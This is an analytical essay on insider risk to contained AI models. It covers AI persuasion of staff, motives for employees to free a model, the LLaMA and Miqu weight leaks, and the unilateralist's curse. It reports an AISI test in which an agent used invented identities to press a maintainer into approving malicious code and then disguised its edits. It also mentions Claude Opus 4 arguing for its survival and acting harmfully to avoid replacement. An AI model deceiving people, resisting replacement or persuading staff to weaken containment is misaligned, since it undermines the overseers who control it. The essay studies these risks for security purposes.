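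In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes incentivised behaviour* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody, and they knew which kind of adviser they had. Neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. More money was at stake than in the earlier donation experiment, but that may not explain the different result, because the experiments also differed in other ways. Participants in the earlier one didn't know they were talking to an AI, and the model was instructed to raise money, whereas an adviser has less reason to press for a donation.

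### An attempt on a real person

The most realistic case so far was accidental. In July 2026 tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 used invented identities to press a software maintainer to approve its malicious code, but the maintainer refused. According to AISI, the agent researched the people who ran the project. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. AISI investigated and found no resulting harm.

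The agent's task was to solve a security challenge, and it tried deception as one route without being told to. AISI interpreted this cautiously, because a faulty task description had led the agent in some runs to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules, and because the institute couldn't yet say how far the agent thought the scenario was fictional. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI catalogued belonged to one sustained line of activity. Still, the behaviour doesn't seem peculiar to one model. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) report in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* that AISI has since built a test for it with a simulated internet, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a similar propensity to deceive users.

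One refusal can't show how often people would refuse. The maintainer could also inspect the code and didn't know the people vouching for it, two advantages that a developer's employee might lack. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The agent asked the maintainer to approve a contribution, which is a normal part of the job, rather than to break a rule.

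### From participants to gatekeepers

An engineer who carried a company's model weights out of the building could lose their career and might be committing a crime. Participants in these experiments risked a small bonus or nothing, and most of the questions were ones on which a reasonable person might change their mind. The experiments therefore provide no estimate of how likely an engineer is to knowingly betray an employer, and a 13-point rise in agreement with a policy can't be converted into one.

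The participants weren't trained staff either, though it isn't obvious how much training would help. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers warned some people in advance that the AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory. Their belief still fell by about 9 points, and the warning made no detectable difference. The effect clearly weakened only when the AI couldn't use evidence and reasoned counterargument. But this AI was arguing against conspiracy theories, and even someone who has been warned should accept good evidence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a little teaching about AI offers some protection on political topics. Security training can also give staff a flat rule, such as never changing a permission at a model's request, which they can follow even if they can't rebut the model's argument.

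The short experiments mostly leave out the working relationship. Staff may use the same system for months and come to depend on it, and some may grow attached to it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied a small version of this. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people couldn't tell the good adviser from the bad one.

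In the first of these experiments, 24 people heard a false argument from a model that had been right every time before. The argument persuaded them more often than chance, though on questions where they had felt least sure. A later experiment compared AI advisers with human ones and found that a good record helped the AI advisers more.

An engineer gets quick feedback on most of a model's work, because the code either runs or fails. If the model is usually right, it is sensible to trust it. But the same model may also recommend opening a network connection or widening its own permissions, where a mistake may not show for weeks. The engineer can't check that recommendation in the same way, but might trust it because the model was right about earlier work. Five conversations with students and other volunteers make this plausible, but don't prove that it happens in companies.

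It also weakens the objection about breach of duty, which applies to a release that the employee recognises as one. An engineer who approves a routine-looking request may not think that they are releasing anything, much as the software maintainer would only have been accepting a contribution. The quiz experiments match this situation more closely than the political ones, and in them a model could lead a fair number of people to a wrong answer even when they had money at stake. Eight experts surveyed by Levy and colleagues estimated that a scheming AI would raise the chance of harmful decisions by about 20 to 30 percentage points on average, but their estimates varied widely.

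### The missing experiment

To settle the question, researchers would have to test staff at an AI developer who have real access and have worked with a model for several months. The model would then try to persuade them to break a rule using a harmless decoy, such as by copying a file that only looked like model weights. It would argue openly for a release with some staff and hide the forbidden step in an ordinary request to others. Another group would get the same request from a human colleague, and a control group would get no request, to show how often people break the rule anyway.

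The researchers would count how many people complied and how many reported the attempt, since one early report could warn everyone else. Staff would have to agree beforehand to unannounced tests, as employees at many companies do with fake phishing emails.

Levy and colleagues outline a related design in which one model argues for the correct decision and another for an incorrect one, on problems too hard for people to solve unaided. They expect recruitment to be difficult because employees of the leading developers are in demand. Studies of gradual persuasion would also take a long time and raise ethical problems.

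Sample size is a further obstacle. Suppose that the example laboratory tested all forty people who can copy its weights, and all forty refused. If their decisions were independent, the true rate of giving in could still be as high as 7% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). To show that the rate was below 0.5%, about 600 people would have to be tested and all refuse, so several developers would have to pool their results. A trial at one laboratory could still expose a serious weakness. If each employee had a 10% chance of giving in, the chance that all forty would refuse is less than 2%.

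## Why an insider might want to free a system

The people in the persuasion experiments had no prior wish to help the model, but an employee might, and would then need little or no persuading. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) treats motive as one of three things a rogue insider needs, along with means and opportunity. The motives it lists include personal grievance, misguided ideology and espionage for a foreign power.

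Some of these motives are better documented than others. At least one engineer has stolen an AI company's secrets for money, and another broke his employer's rules on a model's behalf out of moral concern. Other motives are plausible but have no well-documented cases. A developer also needs to know which motive an employee has, because a pay rise won't reassure someone who thinks the model is suffering.

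### Moral concern

If an AI system can suffer or has wishes of its own, it may be wrong to confine it, experiment on it or delete it. An employee who believes this may feel partly to blame for what the company does, and could see letting the system out as a rescue. The company's rules wouldn't convince them that the treatment was acceptable, just as they wouldn't if the company were mistreating a person.

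The best-known case, from 2022, involved LaMDA, a Google conversational model far weaker than today's. Blake Lemoine, a software engineer, was testing it for biased language about subjects such as religion and gender. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that after months of conversations he concluded that LaMDA "has become a person" and that Google should ask its consent before experimenting on it. In TechTarget's interview *Ex-Google engineer Blake Lemoine discusses sentient AI*, he more cautiously called its sentience a working hypothesis. By then he routinely asked LaMDA's permission before each experiment, and asking took 15 to 30 seconds. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) uses the case as an example of unintended persuasion, because Google had never meant LaMDA to convince anyone that it was sentient.

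Lemoine first took his concern to his superiors. In a blog post quoted by Dazed, he wrote that they "literally laughed in my face". He said the head of the team responsible for assessing his claim told him that no evidence could change her mind, because programs can't be sentient. He then invited a lawyer to his home to talk to LaMDA. In *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022), Lemoine said that LaMDA had asked for one. He also took documents to a US senator, Red Herring reported, and published transcripts of his conversations with LaMDA. Google put him on leave in June and fired him in July. It called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said that he had kept violating its employment and data security policies "despite lengthy engagement" with him.

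Lemoine went public, but LaMDA stayed on Google's systems, and accounts of the case don't suggest that he tried to copy it or give it new access. He wanted Google to treat LaMDA differently, and he turned to people who might be able to make that happen. No confirmed case of an insider freeing an AI system for the system's sake seems to be public, though a company where this happened would have reasons to keep it quiet.

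A serious internal hearing might weaken this motive, but it is unclear from Lemoine's case how much. He felt that Google had dismissed him, yet he also said that some colleagues took him very seriously and that his data made the company more cautious. He still went public. A hearing may do more to keep a worried employee talking than to change their mind.

The belief that AI systems have some consciousness is common. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) cites a 2024 University of Waterloo survey of 300 people in the United States, in which 67% attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and frequent users were more likely to do so. The survey is small and predates current models. It is also a poor guide to what an AI company's staff believe, because they know more than most people about how models work but also spend more time with them.

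If the forty people in the example laboratory who can copy the weights resembled those respondents, about 27 of them would think the model was at least slightly conscious. Companies would lose models far more often than they do if this belief were enough to make someone free one. Similarly, most people probably think pigs are conscious, but very few break into farms to free them.

### Attachment

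A person can want to save a model without any theory of consciousness, just because they like it and the company is about to switch it off. Users of GPT-4o showed this most clearly. OpenAI launched the model in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default for 451 days. It removed GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, but restored it within days because so many users protested. In February 2026 OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT for good, with about two weeks' notice.

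Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship and 31% cited the way it talked. Wu used another AI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts and has not finished checking its reliability, so Wu's percentages are approximate.

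Most of these users wanted OpenAI to keep running the model, which wouldn't have required anyone to let it out. Among the posts with a specific demand, 42% asked for continued access. Only 976 posts, or 3.5%, asked for long-term preservation, published weights or some other way to use the model independently. razomua.media's *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o* reports that more than 22,000 people signed a petition to keep the model. A petition to publish it, described in Damore's *Open Source GPT-4o Petition* (2026), had 1,234 signatures the day after the model's retirement.

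Campaigners who did want the weights tried to limit their requests. *Save GPT-4o*, another petition, proposed a licence for non-commercial research, and the #keep4o community asked in a press release for only the part of the model that handles text. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that other users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o.

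People who demand an independent copy may be motivated more by principle than by affection. Arguments about users' rights and about the public interest each appeared in roughly a quarter of those 976 posts, while appeals to trust or a relationship appeared in 15%. An insider who took the weights out might likewise be fond of the model but think mainly about who has the right to take it away.

This does not show how an employee attached to a model would behave, because the users had no access to the weights and could not copy them. The little evidence about staff is mixed. Wu quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. Anthropic described its Claude Opus 3 model as beloved by many users inside and outside the company.

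Attachment can also influence a company's official decisions. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built to be emotionally responsive can lead users to fight its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety problem. In a mild example, OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025 after users objected to its removal. The model was already a public product, so restoring it released nothing new, but a company could face the same pressure after withdrawing a model for safety reasons.

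### Keeping the weights of retired models

An employee is most likely to act in a hurry if they think the company is about to permanently delete a model. Anthropic has removed much of the reason for its own staff to fear this. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model deployed for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. When Anthropic retires a model, it will also interview the model and record any preferences, though it doesn't promise to act on them. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement and asked for better support for users who would miss it.

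Anthropic did more for Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company said paying users could keep using the model. It also gave Opus 3 a newsletter, because the model had asked for somewhere to share its reflections. Staff review the essays and post them by hand, so Anthropic granted the request without giving the model any new access. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing about the original promise in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called its measures excellent first steps that went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

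Anthropic gave four reasons for keeping the weights of retired models. Some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, some users value particular models, researchers still want to study old ones, and the models might have experiences that matter morally. The policy may also deter insiders, though Anthropic didn't list that as a reason. If the weights are safe in storage, an employee who objects to a model's retirement doesn't need to rescue it and can spend years arguing for its return. Anthropic says on its *Model deprecations* page that it hopes to make past models publicly available again, which gives that employee a reason to wait.

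Storing a retired model's weights wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to the confinement itself, or to experiments without consent, as Lemoine did. It also gives the company more files to protect. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report who can access the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. Under Anthropic's promise to keep its retired models' weights, the number of such models can only grow.

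Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has a more basic objection. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), he argues that AI systems are not conscious and that consciousness probably requires a living body. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which treats the model's moral status as an open question. Claude then expresses the same uncertainty, and people take this as a sign that it may have moral status. Suleyman worries most that a model that has learned to expect rights will act as if it were entitled to them, and that controlling it "may well be impossible". He told Reuters, in an interview carried by CNA as *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic's approach to AI consciousness*, that teaching Claude it might deserve welfare would make it much harder to turn off. Microsoft competes with Anthropic, but Suleyman credits Anthropic's leaders with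 good faith.

He would weaken the insider's motive by changing the model instead of the company's treatment of it. In an August 2025 essay quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that AI "must not trigger human empathy circuits" by claiming to suffer or to want autonomy. A sympathetic employee has less to respond to if the model never makes such claims. He also wants developers to keep speculation about a model's inner life out of its training and publish it separately for public review, according to The Tribune's *Will have disastrous impact on humanity* (2026).

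Suleyman's objection applies much more strongly to training a model than to storing one. Storing a model doesn't change what it has learned, although later models may read about the promise in their training data. Suleyman and Anthropic also interpret the same behaviour differently. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival, and it took harmful actions when it had no other way to avoid replacement. Anthropic concluded that it should train models to accept retirement and also make retirement less threatening, while Suleyman would say that a developer should never encourage a model to think it has interests to defend. Researchers could test part of this disagreement by training two otherwise identical models, one with the passages on welfare and one without, and comparing how they respond to being shut down.

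The effect on staff is just as uncertain. Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA was sentient in 2022, long before Anthropic published Claude's constitution, and Google, his employer, rejected the idea. A model can therefore seem like a person to somebody even if its training document doesn't mention welfare. But when an employer says that its models might deserve moral concern, its employees have more reason to take a model's plea seriously. Welfare measures could plausibly make more people worry about a model while giving each of them less reason to act alone.

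### Money and foreign recruitment

An insider could steal for money without holding any particular view about AI. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. It was the Justice Department's first conviction for economic espionage related to AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026). Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account. The secrets mainly concerned Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres, and the reports of the case don't mention model weights.

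Ding had much to gain. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was starting his own company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying Google's technology. He also applied to a talent programme that prosecutors said was sponsored by the Chinese government, and wrote that he planned to help China reach an international level of computing power. It is hard to tell how much of that statement was patriotism and how much was what an applicant would be expected to write.

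Prosecutors alleged that he pasted material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, and that a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building while he was in China. The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026) reports that the scheme collapsed in late 2023, when Google learned that he had presented his company to investors in China. He had made his last upload months earlier. His lawyer argued that the documents couldn't be trade secrets because thousands of employees had access to them.

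An engineer who sold model weights in this way would be releasing the model, even though both the engineer and the buyer would want to keep the copy secret. Other people may also think AI companies' secrets are worth the risk. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that US prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

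The threat of prison didn't stop Ding, who faced up to 15 years for each count of espionage. Employees who own shares in the company may be less tempted to steal its secrets, because a leak could make those shares less valuable, but a founder's stake in a new company could easily be worth more. To counter foreign recruitment, Delaney and colleagues suggest training staff to recognise coercion and giving them a confidential way to report that someone is targeting them. This could help an employee who is being pressured and wants a way out, but not one who is happy with the offer. They also quote Anthropic's admission, in a February 2026 risk report, that it had not achieved the security needed to defend against sophisticated insiders.

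### Beliefs about who should have AI

An insider could also free a model to serve a cause. People often argue publicly for some of these causes, but the idea that holding such a view would lead an insider to take a model's weights out of the organisation is mostly supposition.

An insider might free a system out of a belief in openness. Supporters of openness think that AI is too important for a few companies to control and that people should be able to run, study and change the models that affect them. The heads of AI companies sometimes make a similar case. When OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the aim was to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible", Fortune (2025) reported. An employee who agrees may ask why the same aim shouldn't apply to the next model, and suspect that the company is using talk of danger as an excuse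 to protect a product. Model weights have leaked before, but a leak alone doesn't show the leaker's motive.

A developer can weaken this motive by publishing the models it considers safe to publish, and by letting outside researchers examine the others. This helps least with contained models, where weakening the motive matters most, because the company has usually decided it can't publish them yet. The company would have to convince its own staff that the danger is real, ideally with test results they can check.

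A rarer belief is that AI should eventually succeed humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" and thought that people should help them and then step aside. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and shouldn't fear it. On this view, people shouldn't hold back more capable minds, just as parents shouldn't hold back children who surpass them, and permanently confining such minds would be a prejudice in favour of our own species. Neither man argues for stealing a model, but an insider who accepted this view might think containment was delaying something good.

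Even an insider who holds this view has reasons to wait. A worthy successor would presumably need good values as well as great abilities, and a model still in containment may have neither. Releasing a flawed one could ruin the future the insider hopes for. The view would be more dangerous in someone who thought any sufficiently intelligent system was bound to be good.

Other insiders might fear their employer more than the model. Often, only a company's own staff can use its most capable model. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and Delaney and colleagues note that such models get little outside scrutiny. An employee could conclude that a few executives hold unchecked power, and that giving everyone a copy of the model would distribute that power more evenly. But this would also give the model to criminals and hostile governments,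 who may be worse owners than the employer.

This employee would do better to disclose information than to release the model. Lemoine said that the public's knowledge of what happens inside AI companies depends entirely on engineers "going rogue and informing the public". This supports whistleblowing, which can expose a company without letting anyone else run its model. Outside oversight should further weaken the motive to release the model. California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, so an employee who knows the description is false has something specific to report.

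### Grievance

A resentful employee may mainly want to hurt the company. They may have lost a promotion or a job, or watched managers ignore a warning that later proved right. Because nobody can recall a leaked model, leaking one would do lasting damage. Official guidance on insider threats often lists grievance as a motive, but it is less clear that grievance has ever led anyone to release an advanced AI model.

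Lemoine had grounds for resentment as well as a moral concern, and he accused Google of religious discrimination. His case shows how the two motives can combine, since an employee who starts out worried about a model may end up angry at the people who wouldn't listen. Treating staff fairly, especially when rejecting their concerns, should therefore weaken both motives.

### Deadlines and convenience

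Many people who weaken containment will not want to free anything. Suppose an agent could finish a job tonight if it could download one piece of software, but permission for the connection takes three days. An engineer might open the connection anyway, seeing it as a small favour to the team. The engineer plans to close it in the morning, and colleagues have done the same without trouble. This is still a release if the engineer knows that the agent will then be able to reach the internet.

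It is easy to imagine someone at the testing company Irregular deliberately weakening containment to meet its tight schedules, but the schedules don't show that anyone did.

Pride can also lead an insider to want a system released. People who have spent a year building a system usually want to see it used, but a contained system has few users and earns nothing from customers. Executives feel this pressure too. An engineer who has watched the model do excellent work may come to see the remaining restrictions as a formality.

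Warnings about hostile spies or suffering machines won't deter staff who break security rules just to get their work done, because these staff don't recognise themselves in the warnings. It would probably help more to make the permitted route faster, for example with a test environment that already contains the software agents most often need. An engineer who can get a connection approved in ten minutes has little reason to open one without approval. Delaney and colleagues recommend reporting every case in which staff disregard security rules, whether or not they meant harm. A developer could use these reports to find out which rules its staff keep breaking.

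## Why the risk grows when many people can each act alone

Each of these motives can be dangerous even if it is rare. When many people can each release a system alone, only one of them has to act for the weights to end up beyond the laboratory's control.

### From one person to forty

Let p be the chance that one person releases the system in a given year, and n the number of people who could. Each person holds back with probability 1 − p. If their decisions are independent, all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one release is:

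1 − (1 − p)^n

In the example laboratory, each of 40 people (n) has a 0.005 probability (p) of releasing the AI in a given year. The probability that all forty hold back is 0.995^40, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of a release each year. Over five years the chance is 63%. Yet an employer could reasonably call each of them trustworthy, since each is 99.5% likely to hold back in any given year.

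If only ten people could copy the weights, the annual risk would be about 5%. Halving either p or n would cut the risk from 18% to between 9% and 10%, so making people more reliable helps about as much as giving fewer people access. But a laboratory can only guess at p, while it can count the accounts with access.

The formula assumes that people decide independently. But colleagues share an employer, and they may all be talking to the same persuasive model. A round of layoffs, or a test result suggesting that the model suffers, would affect all forty at once. Suppose each person's chance of releasing the model is 0.1% in nine years out of ten and 4.1% in the tenth, an average of 0.5%. The laboratory's risk is then 4% in an ordinary year and 81% in the bad one, an average of about 12%. A shared cause lowers the long-run average but concentrates the risk in the bad years, and a laboratory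 that estimated p in ordinary years would badly underestimate the risk in those years.

People also differ in how likely they are to act. This hardly changes the total risk. If one employee had a 20% chance of acting and the other thirty-nine had none, the risk would be 20% instead of 18%. These differences matter much more when the laboratory cuts the list to ten, because the cut removes either all of the risk or none of it, depending on whether that employee stays on the list.

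### Two leaks

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of four language models, to outside researchers. People in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would decide on each application individually and license the models only for noncommercial research. The New York Times (2023) reported that 4,000 researchers outside the company received the model.

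The restriction lasted a week. On Friday 3 March, someone posted a link to the weights on the anonymous message board 4chan, and it spread quickly, as CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* describes. The link led to a torrent, which lets people download files from one another instead of from a central server. The AI researcher Shawn Presser, writing as shawwn (2023), noticed that whoever made the torrent had accidentally included the personal download link Meta had sent them. He concluded that the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee, and thought Meta could probably trace the link.

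Presser also publicised the link, which was much faster than the torrent. Meta shut the link off within two hours, and about 90 minutes later he had put up his own copy. Meta then sent removal requests to the sites that hosted copies. After a 20 March notice from Meta (2023) about Presser's download script, GitHub acted against a network of 403 repositories. None of this could recall the copies people had already downloaded.

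In Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but said the company's release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta also said it would not give up open research. In July 2023, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

In a US Senate (2023) letter to Meta's chief executive, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called the protections "seemingly minimal" and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. A simple calculation supports their argument. If 4,000 people each had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak was 98%. For a leak to be less likely than not, each person's chance would have had to be below about one in 5,800, and an application form is unlikely to select people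 that reliably.

The licence did restrain some researchers. A Stanford team built a variant called Alpaca, and *Runaway LLaMA* reports that the team withheld the weights while discussing the matter with Meta. But careful recipients could not keep LLaMA private once one careless or defiant recipient had posted it.

The French developer Mistral had a similar leak, although it had shared its model with only a few selected customers. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat. The model did very well in early tests, and in one it beat every language model except GPT-4, The Decoder reported.

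In a post on 31 January, reproduced by Dataconomy (2024), Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. The leaked file was an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2. It was quantised (compressed by storing its numbers less precisely) and carried a watermark to identify it as Mistral's. Mensch didn't say what the customers had agreed to, only that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly". He left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but didn't demand the file's removal.

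A developer that shares weights with a customer has to count each of the customer's employees who can copy them. If the example laboratory gave its weights to three companies, and 20 people at each could copy them, n would rise from 40 to 100 and the annual risk from 18% to 39%. The laboratory would not have hired or vetted any of the 60 additional people.

Both companies generally favoured openness, and neither was restricting its model because it thought a leak would be catastrophic. The leaks are good evidence that weights leak quickly from a loosely controlled group, but weaker evidence about how people would treat a model they believed to be dangerous.

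### The most optimistic person decides

Presser shared his copy of LLaMA because he thought it would do good, and he expected the gains from such technology to exceed the harm by at least ten to one. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told CyberScoop that the leak had left the model in "the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. Both men may have been trying in good faith to judge what was best for everyone, but the model could spread even if only one of them was in favour.

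Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. In their model, several people can each take an action that affects everybody, and all of them care only about the common good. Each person estimates the value of the action and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors that average out to zero. But someone will act if even one estimate is positive, and the highest estimate tends to be further above the true value in a larger group.

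Auctions have the same structure. If all the bidders are guessing what an oil field is worth, the winner is the one who guessed highest and has probably paid too much.

Suppose that releasing a model would be harmful, with a true value of −1, and that the errors in people's estimates of this value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A person wrongly thinks the release is good only if their error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. If five people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%. With forty people, it is 99.9%.

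The unit here is the typical size of a person's error, so a value of −1 means that the release is bad by about as much as people usually misjudge such things. A worse release is easier to recognise. At about −2.6, only one person in 200 would misjudge it, the same 0.5% as in the example laboratory. But if forty people each considered the question once a year, the chance that at least one of them would release the AI in a given year would still be 18%.

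A cautious workforce lowers the risk, but the risk still grows with the number of people who can act alone. An earlier version of the argument, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), proves that the chance of a mistaken release approaches certainty as the group grows, unless errors of judgement have a maximum size and the release is too harmful for even the largest error to make it seem worthwhile. The result holds even if most people lean towards pessimism, provided that a large enough error remains possible.

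### Majorities and vetoes

If the same five people must decide by majority vote, they approve the harmful release only if at least three misjudge it, which happens 3% of the time. But a rule that prevents bad releases can also prevent good ones. The table below shows both kinds of error for five people, first for a release worth −1 and then for one worth +1.

| Approvals needed | Harmful release goes ahead | Beneficial release is blocked |
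|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any two | 18% | 0.3% |
| A majority of three | 3% | 3% |
| Any four | 0.3% | 18% |
| All five | 0.01% | 58% |

If everyone must agree to a release, the most pessimistic person decides. A beneficial release fails if even one of the five mistakenly thinks it harmful, which happens 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. Their example is the Norse god Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld agreed to free if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed in the underworld.

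Mistaken refusals and mistaken approvals may differ greatly in the harm they do. A committee that wrongly refuses to publish a model's weights can meet again next month with new test results, but it cannot take back weights it has published. For an irreversible release, an organisation may therefore reasonably accept many more mistaken refusals to avoid one mistaken approval. For a change that an administrator can reverse in minutes, approval by a majority or even two people may be enough.

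The number of approvals required also changes whom a persuasive person or system has to convince. *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* (2024) finds that when a project needs everyone's agreement, the proposer's problem reduces to convincing the person least inclined to accept. Where any of forty people in a laboratory can act alone, a system that can talk to all of them needs to convince only the one who is easiest to persuade. The average effects in persuasion experiments may therefore understate the risk in such a laboratory.

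These figures again depend on independent errors. The mathematician John Cook gives the example of 10,000 people who vote independently, each with a 51% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, but Cook (2014) warns that independence is unrealistic in most cases. Five approvers who all rely on the same mistaken safety report may all make the same mistake. If they always err together, the harmful release goes ahead 16% of the time under every rule in the table, just as if one person had decided. The 2013 paper cites work showing that a certain amount of correlation does not make majority voting worse. Still, approvers are a much better safeguard when they examine separate evidence than when they all sign the same summary.

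### What a well-meaning insider should do

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation should act alone less often, by enough to cancel the group's bias. The obvious first step is to talk, since an engineer who thinks the world would be better off if the model were released may change their mind on hearing what a colleague found in testing. But people may not know who else could act, sharing the facts may itself be dangerous, and well-informed people can still disagree.

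An engineer who cannot consult anyone can still correct for the curse by asking how good the release would be if everyone else with the same power had considered it and decided against it. Someone who is the only person in favour has probably overestimated the release's value. In the version of the model that Bostrom and colleagues solve, harmful and beneficial releases are equally likely beforehand, and each person acts only if their estimate exceeds a threshold. The best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four.

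With four people and no threshold, a release worth −1 goes ahead about half the time. A threshold of 1 cuts that to 9%, while one of the four still carries out a release worth +1 about 94% of the time. But a real engineer has no such numbers, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that the calculation will often be infeasible.

Their simpler suggestion is for people to keep their own opinions but let someone else decide, or in their words, "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because height doesn't depend on optimism. More sensible options are to follow an existing law or procedure, to hold a majority vote among those able to act, or, if a vote is impossible, to act only if a majority would probably have approved. The mailing-list post *Unilateralist* finds that a majority vote roughly halves the losses that remain after everyone adopts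 the best threshold, and that sharing the actual estimates is only slightly better than voting.

An AI developer has usually already established who may approve a release. Following that procedure solves the problem within the company but not between companies. If five developers have equally capable models and each decides separately whether to publish, the most optimistic one determines whether such a model is released. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about nations that each follow only their own laws.

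Who should vote is also debatable. The forty people in the example laboratory have access because their work requires it, which does not make them good judges of what is best for the public, and everyone else would have to live with the result. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem without settling it. Including outsiders is also difficult in practice, because they may be unable to judge a secret model without learning what the developer is trying to protect.

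All of these remedies work only if the person who might act alone cooperates. They could help a conscientious employee who had never noticed that thirty-nine colleagues faced the same choice, but they would not stop someone like Linwei Ding, who wanted the secrets for himself. To stop such people, a laboratory needs technology that makes acting alone impossible.

### When the lone dissenter is right

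Many people in history were right to ignore the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, although most of the officials with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. If he had imagined a vote among those officials and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. The 2013 paper also cites Galileo, who should have obeyed the Church on a strict reading of the principle, and acknowledges that this is embarrassing.

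Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone successes better than lone failures, such as that of Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 and started a plague. They add that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public, and that in societies that were too deferential, the curse may have been useful because it offset the deference. They accept the implication that removing the curse alone could make things worse where people still defer too much.

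*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people still defer too much, because they fear punishment, feel loyal to their group or simply copy one another. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, suggests that people may already conform by about the right amount without thinking about it. An AI company's employees have reasons to conform, since someone who takes the weights risks dismissal and perhaps prison. Those penalties work much like a raised threshold. But the 0.5% in the example laboratory is already each person's chance of acting despite the penalties, so they are no reason to expect a figure below 18%.

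The essay's heroes also offer less support for releasing an AI than they seem to. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm in 1983, is famous for holding back, so his case supports giving one person a veto over an irreversible act. Ignaz Semmelweis wanted doctors to wash their hands, which a hospital could try for a month and then abandon. Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler are closer to the employee who wants to rescue a suffering model, but they had no reason to doubt that the people they saved were people. The employee has to be right both that the model is a person and that releasing it would be safe, when most colleagues with the same evidence disagree.

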